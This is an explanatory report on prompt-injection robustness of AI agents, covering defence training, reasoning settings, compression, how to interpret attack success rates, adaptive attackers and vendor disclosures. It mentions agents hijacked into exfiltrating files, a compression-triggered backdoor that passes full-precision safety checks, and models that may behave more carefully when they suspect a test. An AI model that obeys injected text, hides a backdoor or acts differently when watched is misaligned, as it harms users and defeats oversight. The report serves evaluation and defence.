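Having more attacks to train on doesn't guarantee a better defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran those two older tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. *PIPETTE* then trained copies of the models on each collection and attacked the copies with three methods not used in the training. The table shows how many of 40 tasks were hijacked by whichever method did best. In imitation training, a model learns to copy the steps it would take if there were no attack.

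| Model and type of training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, correctly reported that training on the larger set of attacks left agents easier to hijack in three of the four tests. "Easier" here means easier than the copy trained on the other tool's attacks, not easier than a model without that training. Two of the three differences amount to only one or two tasks, so the finding rests largely on the first row. Zorz adds that the 40 tasks were known weak spots, where simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

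He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing one successful trick. A model trained on thousands of rephrasings may learn to resist only that trick. To test this, they sorted the attacks by underlying strategy and measured how well each collection, as it grew, covered attacks outside it. For both tools, coverage stopped improving early. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because the experiment compared two different tools rather than varied and repetitive samples from the same one. For Llama-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size, with 1,783 and 1,671 attacks.

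Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for succeeding with a strategy it hasn't used before, and its coverage rose well above that of the other two. Attackers who kept revising their injections hijacked PIPETTE-trained agents on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. Some of that improvement may come from PIPETTE's different method of training the defender.

The standard training also made agents less useful. With imitation training, Llama-8B had some of the lowest hijacking counts in the table, but it completed only about 16% of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 40% before training. Part of its apparent security may come from giving up on tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks after training with PIPETTE, up from 62% before.

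### Does extra reasoning help?

Many models can write out their reasoning before acting, and deployers can often choose how much they reason. With more reasoning, a model has more chances to recognize that an instruction came from a third party, but also more chances to find a reason to follow it. Jia and colleagues replayed simulated tasks up to the moment when the agent read an injection, then let the agent continue several times with reasoning off and several times with it on. The table gives the share of these runs in which the agent followed the injection.

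| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 32% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 80% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 6% | 51% |

The models faced different sets of tasks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Reasoning made both Qwen models more resistant to injection and made Gemini and Nemotron clearly less resistant. Jia and colleagues did not establish why. Nemotron may have been too weak without reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions, so its 6% may be another case of a weak model looking safe. All the models continued from histories that Qwen3-8B had produced without reasoning, so they may behave differently in their own conversations.

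Reasoning also made the outcome less predictable. For most of the models, two runs from the same point agreed 90% to 99% of the time without reasoning and 65% to 94% with it. A deployer who tests a reasoning agent should therefore run each attack more than once.

Reasoning settings with the same name work differently across vendors, so a result for one model may not apply to another. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss models were trained to follow effort keywords, while Qwen3 enforces a limit by interrupting the reasoning.

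### Fine-tuning and compression

Robustness can change again after the developer releases a model. Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, or compress it by storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

Fine-tuning can change a model's resistance to injection. He and colleagues tested four retrained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 40 tasks, and attackers hijacked between 5 and 19 of them, depending on the copy. All four copies were trained to resist attacks, which is not the aim when a company fine-tunes a model on its old correspondence. The best evidence about that kind of fine-tuning concerns harmful requests from users rather than injection. *GradShield* (2026) cites a study in which as few as 100 examples from harmless datasets pushed a model towards unsafe behaviour. Its researchers deliberately selected unusual examples,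 so an ordinary set of company emails may do less damage.

The evidence on compression is weaker and indirect. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), attempts to get prohibited content from an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B succeeded 3.1% of the time at 16-bit precision, 4.8% at 8-bit and 4.0% at 4-bit. These changes are small and don't grow steadily with compression. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models recommended software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. Compression to 4 bits raised the rate by more than half in models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, but by only 6.6% in one with 14 billion, and lowered the rate in one with 7 billion.

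Anyone who downloads a model from an unknown publisher has another reason to test the compressed copy. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes earlier research in which a malicious publisher could prepare a model that passed safety checks at full precision and misbehaved only after it was compressed.

### What a buyer can infer

Resistance to injection depends on how a particular release was trained, which customers can't tell from a price list. Price, size and release date predict resistance only to the extent that they reflect that training. GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5-Mini-R are the same size, but in one test, one resisted fewer than half the attacks and the other resisted all of them.

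Release date is probably the most useful of the three when a developer trains every new model against stronger attacks, as OpenAI says it has done with its recent GPT releases. The newest model from such a developer is a sensible first candidate for the mail assistant. But the results for Luna and Terra suggest that some models in the range may benefit less than others.

A buyer can learn more by asking the vendor how it trained and tested the exact model on offer. The number of attacks used in training is of little use unless the vendor can also describe how varied they were. It is more useful to know whether the tests included kinds of attacks and tasks that were left out of training, and how many ordinary tasks the model still completed. If the buyer then fine-tunes the model on its own emails or runs a compressed copy, the vendor's answers no longer describe the model in use.

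## How should a published attack success rate be read?

Vendors often answer questions about injection with an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. One model can have many such rates. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts on one benchmark, in 3.70% of attempts against a web-browsing agent (and none when the agent ran with extra safeguards), and at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios. The results differ because the tests differed in what the attackers faced, how many attempts they had, and what Anthropic counted.

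A buyer today would look first at Opus 5.5, released in September, which Anthropic found similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reported. The July card is still useful to learn from because it gives most results both per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards.

### From one attempt to fifteen

Anthropic worked with Gray Swan, other developers and two government institutes to build a benchmark of 1,130 injections in 28 scenarios. Against Opus 5 without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded at least once 2.0% of the time. The second figure is an attack success rate (ASR) at *k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, with *k* = 15.

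A simple formula links the two. Independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p* all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

ASR at *k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 5 this gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%, but Anthropic measured 2.0%. The gap is wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark. Single attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time, which predicts 37.6% for fifteen attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Rounding doesn't explain this, because even if the true single-attempt rate for Opus 5 were 0.15%, the formula would predict 2.2%.

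The formula goes wrong because it assumes that attacks are equally likely to fail in every scenario. If attacks on Opus 5 never worked in 27 of the 28 scenarios and worked 5.6% of the time in the last one, the average would still be 0.2%. Fifteen attempts at the weak scenario would succeed at least once 58% of the time, which averages to 2.1% over all 28 scenarios, very close to what Anthropic measured. For Sol, the same calculation would give 19.4% if each attempt worked 14.5% of the time in six scenarios and never in the others. These patterns are invented, and others would fit as well, but any variation between scenarios pushes the result below the formula's prediction, because extra attempts add little where the first few have probably succeeded already and nothing where no attack works.

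This offers a deployer little reassurance, because if its mail assistant resembles the weak scenario in the invented example, the risk after fifteen attempts is 58%, not 2.0%.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this variation to forecast the success rate of repeated jailbreak attempts, in which an attacker tries to get prohibited content from a model. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, and fit the curve to a small number of attempts per request. With 100 attempts, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against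 GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

An earlier Gray Swan benchmark shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports its success rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. From the 4.7%, the formula predicts 38.2% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99.2% for 100, which is far too high.

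It therefore makes no sense to compare one vendor's success rate after one attempt with another's after fifteen. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. In a published example they cite, one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival 31%, but the 89% counted a request as broken if the most promising of 392 responses passed the judge, while the 31% came from one response per request.

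### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic's other injection tests used attackers who refine their attacks. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on. The added safeguards in the first two tests were Anthropic's probes. The browsing test used auto mode, which adds a classifier to the probes.

| Test | Attempts | Attempts that succeeded: bare model | Attempts that succeeded: with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once: bare model | Scenarios broken at least once: with safeguards |
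|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The attack success rate for the bare coding agent could accurately be reported as about half a percent of attempts or a third of scenarios. The share of attempts is the better guide to the risk from a stranger who sends one hostile email to many companies, and the share of scenarios is the better guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying against the same company.

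Whether success is counted per attempt or per scenario can also change a comparison between models. In the browsing test, attacks on the bare Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and attacks on the smaller Sonnet 5 in 0.93%, a fourfold difference. But attackers broke 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 and 9 against Sonnet 5, a difference small enough to be chance. The percentages imply roughly 48 successes against Opus 5, more than four per broken scenario, and 12 against Sonnet 5, or just over one. An attack that worked once on Opus 5 tended to work again, which makes it more useful to an attacker than the more scattered successes against Sonnet 5.

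### What the vendor's safeguards contribute

Opus 5's zero attack success rate in the browsing test attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that the zero holds only with auto mode on. Like the near-zero rates for the other Claude models, it mostly reflects the effect of auto mode. Attackers succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 on its own, and in one with auto mode on.

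The probes do less by themselves, and their effect varies. In the coding test, they cut the number of broken scenarios for Opus 5 from 13 to 4. For Mythos 5, they reduced the share of successful attempts only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. In the computer-use test with reasoning off, the rate for Opus 5 rose slightly with the probes on, from 0.39% to 0.43%. Anthropic points out that this is one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which is indistinguishable from noise. A deployer therefore can't estimate the rate with safeguards by lowering the bare model's rate by a standard amount.

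An older test of Anthropic's browser extension shows how switching to a stronger model compares with adding safeguards. Anthropic reported that, without the safeguards, 13.8% of attack attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. Adding the previous version of the safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 reduced its rate to 10.8%, and adding the improved version reduced it to 1.9%. In this test, the improved safeguards helped far more than the stronger model did, but the previous version helped less.

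A company that builds its own browsing agent on Opus 5 through the API should therefore start by assuming that 3.70% of attack attempts will succeed, not zero. That figure may not apply to the company's agent, because Anthropic measured it inside Claude Cowork, with that product's tools and instructions. The probes always run in Cowork, so its customers never use the model without them.

SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), an AI-written digest of a post by Simon Willison, reports an attack on the coding agent that got past auto mode 80% of the time. A secondhand figure for one attack is weak evidence of how often auto mode fails overall, but it is a reason not to assume that the zero attack success rate for browsing also applies to coding.

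### How much zero out of 129 proves

A test with no successful attacks doesn't establish a success rate of zero. Suppose that attackers have a probability *p* of breaking each scenario within ten attempts, and that the scenarios are independent. All 129 then hold with probability (1 − *p*)^129. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

If the true rate were 2.3%, Anthropic would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no broken scenarios. The result rules out much higher rates with reasonable confidence, but it can't distinguish 1% from 0.01%. It also isn't a reason to prefer Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 when both run with auto mode, because they differ by only one scenario.

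The number of scenarios is a safer basis for calculating the limit than the 1,290 attempts. Using the attempts would lower the limit to about 0.23%, but ten attempts at one scenario are not independent tests. If they were, attackers with a 3.70% success rate per attempt would have broken about 31% of the scenarios against the bare Opus 5, rather than the 8.5% they did break.

The computer-use test is smaller still. One broken scenario in 14 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 34% for the true rate. The fixed benchmark's results may be similarly uncertain. If Anthropic ran each of the 1,130 attacks once, the 0.2% for Opus 5 is about two successes, and the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 is about six. Two equally robust models would show a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. More runs per attack would make the estimate more reliable, so a buyer should ask how many there were.

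All of these limits account only for chance. They assume that the deployer's situation is a random draw from the same pool as the test scenarios, which Anthropic selected by hand. Using an assistant to read customer complaints in Portuguese may fall outside that pool.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker revises each attempt after seeing how the last one went, and so can learn "where the defense holds and where it gives way" (*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, 2026).

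An attacker who adapts to a defence can succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that rely on careful prompt wording had held attacks from a standard list to as little as 1%, but adaptive attacks beat both over 95% of the time. The researchers gave their attackers generous computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Their percentages are therefore poor estimates of everyday risk, but good evidence that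 a defence with a low attack success rate on a fixed list can still fail against an adaptive attacker.

Newer models resist injections better, but the gap between standard attacks and a trained attacker remains. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small model to write injections and tested it on 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. Against GPT-5-nano, the best of six standard attacks succeeded 1.60% of the time and the trained attacker 11.49%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 23.60% and 58.00%. Some of the increase may be due to repeated attempts more than better injections, since the trained attacker could try each pairing up to 260 times.

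Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in the Opus 5 card and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". The warning applies to its own success rates of 0.2% and 2.0%, which come from a fixed list. The list is demanding, because Gray Swan's contestants wrote the attacks against earlier models and Anthropic kept the ones that worked on many of them. But fifteen attempts on this benchmark are fifteen ready-made attacks, and the attacker learns nothing between them. The benchmark tests specific cases, so Bruce Schneier's reading of the results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) is fair. He concludes that developers are getting much better at blocking injection "in specific cases", though he thinks it impossible to prevent in general.

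The reader also needs to check which model an "adaptive" attacker practised against. In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models, and its attacks were then tried on Opus 5. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might achieve a success rate above 0.56%.

In other respects, Anthropic's adaptive tests are harsher than real life. The attackers could optimise against the exact scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target's agent is set up and risks detection with every attempt. The card alone doesn't show whether these advantages outweigh the limits on the attackers' practice.

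### Where the attack arrives

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting in which the agent works (the surface). In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents using tools such as email, 3.13% on agents operating a computer's graphical interface, and 2.51% on coding agents. The order varies by model: attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%).

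VentureBeat reported a more extreme case for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No attack worked in the coding test, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. On a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, and the Opus 5 card has 14 computer-use scenarios, so they are probably much less precise than the decimals suggest.

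An attack's success rate can change even within one surface, depending on where the hostile text enters. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by putting the same text in either a tool's output, where an email's contents would appear, or the tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. For Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was 8.8% in the output and 74.6% in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% in the output and 6.8% in the description.

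Moving the text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models. About 39 pairs would have switched if the two rankings were unrelated. For most models, however, the difference was small. Testing only the tool's output understated the worse of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. For a mail assistant whose tools all come from the company's own programmers, the output is the most important entry point. If the company connects tools written by outsiders, it should also want test results for descriptions.

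### What counts as a success

An attack success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. The success rate across 150 cases was 96.0% when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when another language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. For one model, 31 of the 50 responses examined had only translated the request back into English.

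A judge can also bias a comparison against one model even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. If the judge's errors are mostly false alarms for one system and mostly missed failures for the other, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

Tests on agents can avoid much of this by having software check whether the harmful action happened, as Anthropic does in its browsing test. The rate still depends on how success is defined. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the concealment rule lowered the rates considerably. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, it met the further conditions only 23.7% of the time, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. If the mail assistant sends confidential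 files to a stranger and then mentions this in the morning summary, the company has still lost the files. Anyone quoting a rate from a benchmark based on this competition should check whether the same rule applied.

Testers also choose what the attacker is trying to achieve. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) warns that an agent that resists the goals in a test may not resist others, particularly those close to the user's own task. An agent that never forwards files to strangers might still summarise an invoice with the attacker's account number in place of the supplier's.

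### What the security costs in usefulness

*RAISED* (2026) reports two measures of usefulness next to the attack success rate, because an agent can look secure by doing little work. Clean utility is the share of users' tasks the agent completes without an attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes during one. High utility under attack does not show that an agent is safe. Chen and colleagues rewarded their attacker for leaving the user's task intact, and GPT-5-nano completed 90.20% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 80.41% without an attack, so an employee would have seen the assistant work better than usual.

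Anthropic gives no usefulness figures alongside its injection results for Opus 5, so readers can't tell how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked when the attack success rate was zero. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that, as coding agents, Opus 5 helped with sensitive but permitted security work 99.82% of the time and Sonnet 5 91.55%. Sonnet 5 had lower attack success rates in both coding and browsing, which may be partly because it is more cautious in general. This evidence is indirect, because the security work requests came from users and contained no injections.

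### Whether the model recognises the test

If a model infers that it is probably being tested, it may behave more carefully than it would in real use, which would make its published attack success rate too low. In Irarrázaval's public challenge, the assistant inferred from the volume of hostile mail that it was probably part of a security exercise.

Anthropic found that Opus 5 voiced suspicion of being tested less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and doesn't know why. The model may still have suspicions it doesn't voice, since Anthropic examined its internal workings and found cases in which it seemed to take account of a grader without mentioning one. These findings come from tests of general behaviour, and the card has no comparison of injection rates with and without suspicion. A deployer can reduce the problem in its own tests by hiding a few hostile messages among ordinary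 mail instead of sending them in a batch.

### Questions to ask about any figure

The answers to the first four questions determine whether two figures can be compared. The others help a deployer judge how far a figure applies to its own agent.

1. Which model, version and reasoning setting did the testers attack?
2. Is the rate a share of attempts, of distinct attacks or of scenarios, and how many of each were there?
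3. How many attempts did the attacker get per scenario, and what are the rates for one attempt and for the maximum?
4. Which safeguards were running, and will the same ones run in our deployment?
5. Given the number of independent scenarios, how high could the true rate be?
6. Did the attackers use a fixed list or revise their attacks, and did they practise on this model or on others?
7. On which surface did the attack take place, and did the hostile text enter where our agent reads text from strangers?
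8. What counted as a success, who or what judged it, and did the attack also have to stay hidden from the user?
9. How many ordinary tasks did the agent complete with the same model and safeguards when nobody was attacking?
10. Did the testers look for signs that the model recognised the test, and did the success rate change when it did?

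## How are robustness claims advertised, and who checks them?

Buyers usually see robustness claims in launch announcements or news stories, where a table of attack success rates is reduced to one sentence. The test conditions are in the system card, and they often support a narrower claim.

### From a chart to a slogan

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, called the model "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model in the industry". A bar chart below the claim showed attack success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark built from contest attacks. Willison (2025) wrote out the chart's figures the same day in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*.

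| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Opus 4.5 has the lowest rate in every column, so the ranking is correct for these five models. But three of the five are Anthropic's own, so the chart compares Opus 4.5 with only two models from other companies. Later evidence gives more support to the industry-wide claim. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026, Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of 13 models from several companies.

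The slogan ranks models but gives no measure of how hard any of them is to trick. Willison found in the same chart that a single attempt still works about one time in twenty, and ten attempts about one time in three. He concluded that developers must still design applications as if a motivated attacker will get through, and he doubts that training models to resist injection is the way forward. A company can use Anthropic's reading of the chart to choose between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 for its mail assistant, but it needs Willison's to decide whether the assistant may send mail unsupervised.

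Anthropic published the caveats too, but mostly outside the launch post, which gives readers the slogan, the chart and a pointer to the system card. In the card, Anthropic writes that it shares the results "to demonstrate meaningful progress, not to claim the problem is solved", and that determined attackers with time to refine their attempts will probably do better. In a companion post, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, it writes in the same paragraph that Opus 4.5 "sets a new standard" and that injection is "far from a solved problem".

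The card also shows that Opus 4.5's robustness when operating a computer depended on whether extended reasoning was on, which a one-line claim could not convey. With reasoning on, Gray Swan's automated attacker never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. With reasoning off, it eventually succeeded in 28.6% of cases, or 14.3% with Anthropic's safeguards added. A buyer who relied on the one-line claim and then turned off reasoning to save money would have had noticeably less protection.

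The press can also misreport figures from the card. VentureBeat gave 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as Opus 4.5's results in coding, but those figures are from the chart, which covers a different test. In the coding test, with reasoning on, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time on one attempt and 10.0% within 200, so the mistake made the model look about fifteen times easier to hijack on a first attempt. The same article says Opus 4.5 improved roughly sevenfold in coding. That ratio fits the coding table, where Sonnet 4.5 stood at 70.0% after 200 attempts, but not the numbers printed a few lines earlier. The article later calls the gap between model tiers a "procurement factor".

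Headlines can also err by overstating robustness. The Decoder reported in a headline that Opus 5 "may have solved browser-based prompt injection," but explained only in the article that the near-immunity applied in Anthropic's own software.

A top result on one kind of task does not carry over to another. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. In the browsing test in the Opus 5 system card, 29.7% of attack attempts against Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded. Both statements are true, but the first alone would badly mislead a buyer who wants a browsing agent.

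Within two months of Anthropic advertising Opus 4.5 as harder to trick than other models, PromptArmor got Claude Cowork to upload a user's documents to an attacker. According to VentureBeat, the attack worked both when Cowork ran on Claude Haiku and when it ran on Opus 4.5. This doesn't refute the comparison with other models, but it shows that the comparison gives users little assurance that their documents are safe.

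### What developers disclose

In February 2026, VentureBeat compared the system cards of three companies and found large differences. The table adds the later card for Claude Opus 4.8 to that comparison.

| Developer and model | Figures for injection | Effect of repeated attempts | With and without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Attack success rates for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | Yes | Yes, except for tool use |
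| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Benchmark scores | No | No |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Improvement over earlier models only | No | No |

Google called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections". A buyer can't tell from a relative improvement how resistant the model is unless Google also gives the previous model's attack success rate. Halving that rate could mean going from 2% to 1% or from 60% to 30%.

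In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI tested "known" attacks, which it hid in the data the model received from connectors (links to services such as a mailbox) and from function calls (requests the model makes to a developer's own software). Known attacks are a fixed list, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who adapts. Separate scores for connectors and function calls are still useful. NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents, reports that the June 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1.000 for connectors and 0.910 for function calling. About 9% of the function-calling attacks therefore still worked, and many companies would use function calling to connect an agent to their own systems.

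Anthropic discloses the most, including unflattering figures. It reports that professional attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 as it browsed with extended reasoning on, and in 0.5% with safeguards running. Counted by scenario, the rates were 62.8% and 3.9%. It also reports that Opus 4.8 was less robust overall than the older Opus 4.7, and defends this as a better trade-off between robustness and false positives, meaning harmless content that the model mistakes for an attack. It gives no false-positive rate with that defence, so readers have to take the benefit on trust.

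This discourages companies from publishing their worst results, which competitors can quote. A company that publishes only an average looks better without being safer. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and a score of 97% for an OpenAI model can't be compared, because Anthropic chose attacks that skilled people had found in a hard setting and OpenAI averaged over its own environments. A buyer who compared them anyway would punish Anthropic for running the harder test.

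For Meta's and xAI's models, buyers can at least turn to outside tests, such as PromptArmor's FrontierBreach leaderboard.

### A score of 97% and a failure rate of 3%

OpenAI's results for its GPT-6 models reached the public as robustness scores, which give the share of attacks that fail. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026), has a page on prompt injection. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on a test of the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% on indirect injection. GPT-6 Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80% on the same tests.

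Two months earlier the results had circulated in the opposite form. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported average success rates for indirect attacks on the previous generation, taken from an August update to OpenAI's card. Converting everything to attack success rates gives:

| Model line | GPT-5.6, August | GPT-6, October |
|---|---|---|
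| Sol | 3.77% | 2.87% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 4.20% |

Sol's score rose from 96.23% to 97.13%, and Luna's fell from 97.06% to 95.80%. That means Sol's failure rate fell by about a quarter, while Luna's rose by over 40%, making it easier to hijack. Neither change is certain, because the tests may have differed. OpenAI warns in the August card that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, since its datasets and graders change. But a customer moving from one Luna to the next would want to ask about an apparent rise in failures that large, and would be much less likely to notice it in the scores, where the change looks negligible.

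Robustness percentages obscure differences between models most when the scores are close to 100%. Sol's 99.99% and Luna's 99.79% are only 0.2 percentage points apart, but they correspond to 1 and 21 successful attacks in 10,000.

The wording of a figure affects how people judge it. In a 1988 experiment, Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found that people rated minced beef more favourably when the label read "75% lean" than when it read "25% fat". Security readers have good reason to prefer the failure rate, because an attacker can repeat the attempt and expected losses grow in proportion to failures. If the test attacks resembled real ones, a thousand hostile emails to assistants running GPT-6 Sol would produce about 29 hijackings.

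Researchers' use of "saturated" adds to the confusion. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its latest model had saturated several indirect injection benchmarks, with over 97% accuracy. To a researcher, this means that the benchmarks can no longer separate good models from better ones, but the remaining 3% may still be harmful.

The larger number in these reports, 99.99%, is also for the less relevant attack. It covers conflicts between instructions of different rank, while anyone using an AI mail assistant needs the figure for text hidden in emails. Some writers have noticed this difference. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) puts the lower score in its headline, although it takes the score from another blog's analysis and not directly from OpenAI's card. *GPT-6 Astra* (ctsd, 2026), a post by a German IT consultancy, compares the 99.99% with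 an 8.5% failure rate on indirect attacks.

ctsd's 8.5% for Astra shows why such figures are unusable outside their own test. The same test gives 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, which makes Opus 5 the safer choice by that measure. FrontierBreach ranks the two models in the opposite order, though the gap there is small enough to be chance. Setting Astra's 8.5% beside October's 2.87% for Sol would suggest that Sol is three times as robust, but the gap more likely comes from differences between the tests.

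### Who runs the tests

Gray Swan contributed to a large share of the public evidence. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reports five injection tests, and Gray Swan ran or supplied the attacker for four of them: the benchmark of contest attacks, a live contest with prizes, and the automated attacks on coding and on computer use. The 2026 competition that OpenClaw's developers cite also took place on Gray Swan's platform. AI labs and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored it, and lab employees co-wrote the paper about it.

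There are good reasons for labs to fund such work and take part in it. Skilled attackers cost money, and a lab can give testers things that outsiders lack, such as unreleased models or versions with the filters turned off. Testers need the unfiltered versions to separate the model's own robustness from the effect of the vendor's safeguards. Contests also keep the attacks current. The published results don't read like advertising, since participants hijacked every model in the 2026 competition.

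The objection is that a sponsor can influence a result without changing the data, by deciding which surfaces to test, how many attempts to allow, what counts as success and which results to put in a launch post. A testing company that sells to the labs has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Co-authors from the labs may influence which comparison goes into the abstract even if they don't affect the numbers.

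Anthropic's week-long live contest guarded against some of these problems, but not all. Gray Swan hid the models' identities from participants throughout, so nobody could go easy on the sponsor's model. The contest covered 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browsing. Each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model, which kept a single trick from dominating the count. Claude models ran without Anthropic's product safeguards, while rival models ran in their normal production configuration, which may have included safeguards, so the comparison may have been unfair to Claude. But Anthropic still chose whether and how to publish the result, which it summarised as a lead over "all comparable frontier models".

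A robustness test is least independent when a company tests a model with the same attacker it trained the model against, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red and GPT-5.6. Training against an attacker is a sensible way to make a model safer, but testing with that attacker is a poor measure of the model's safety against others.

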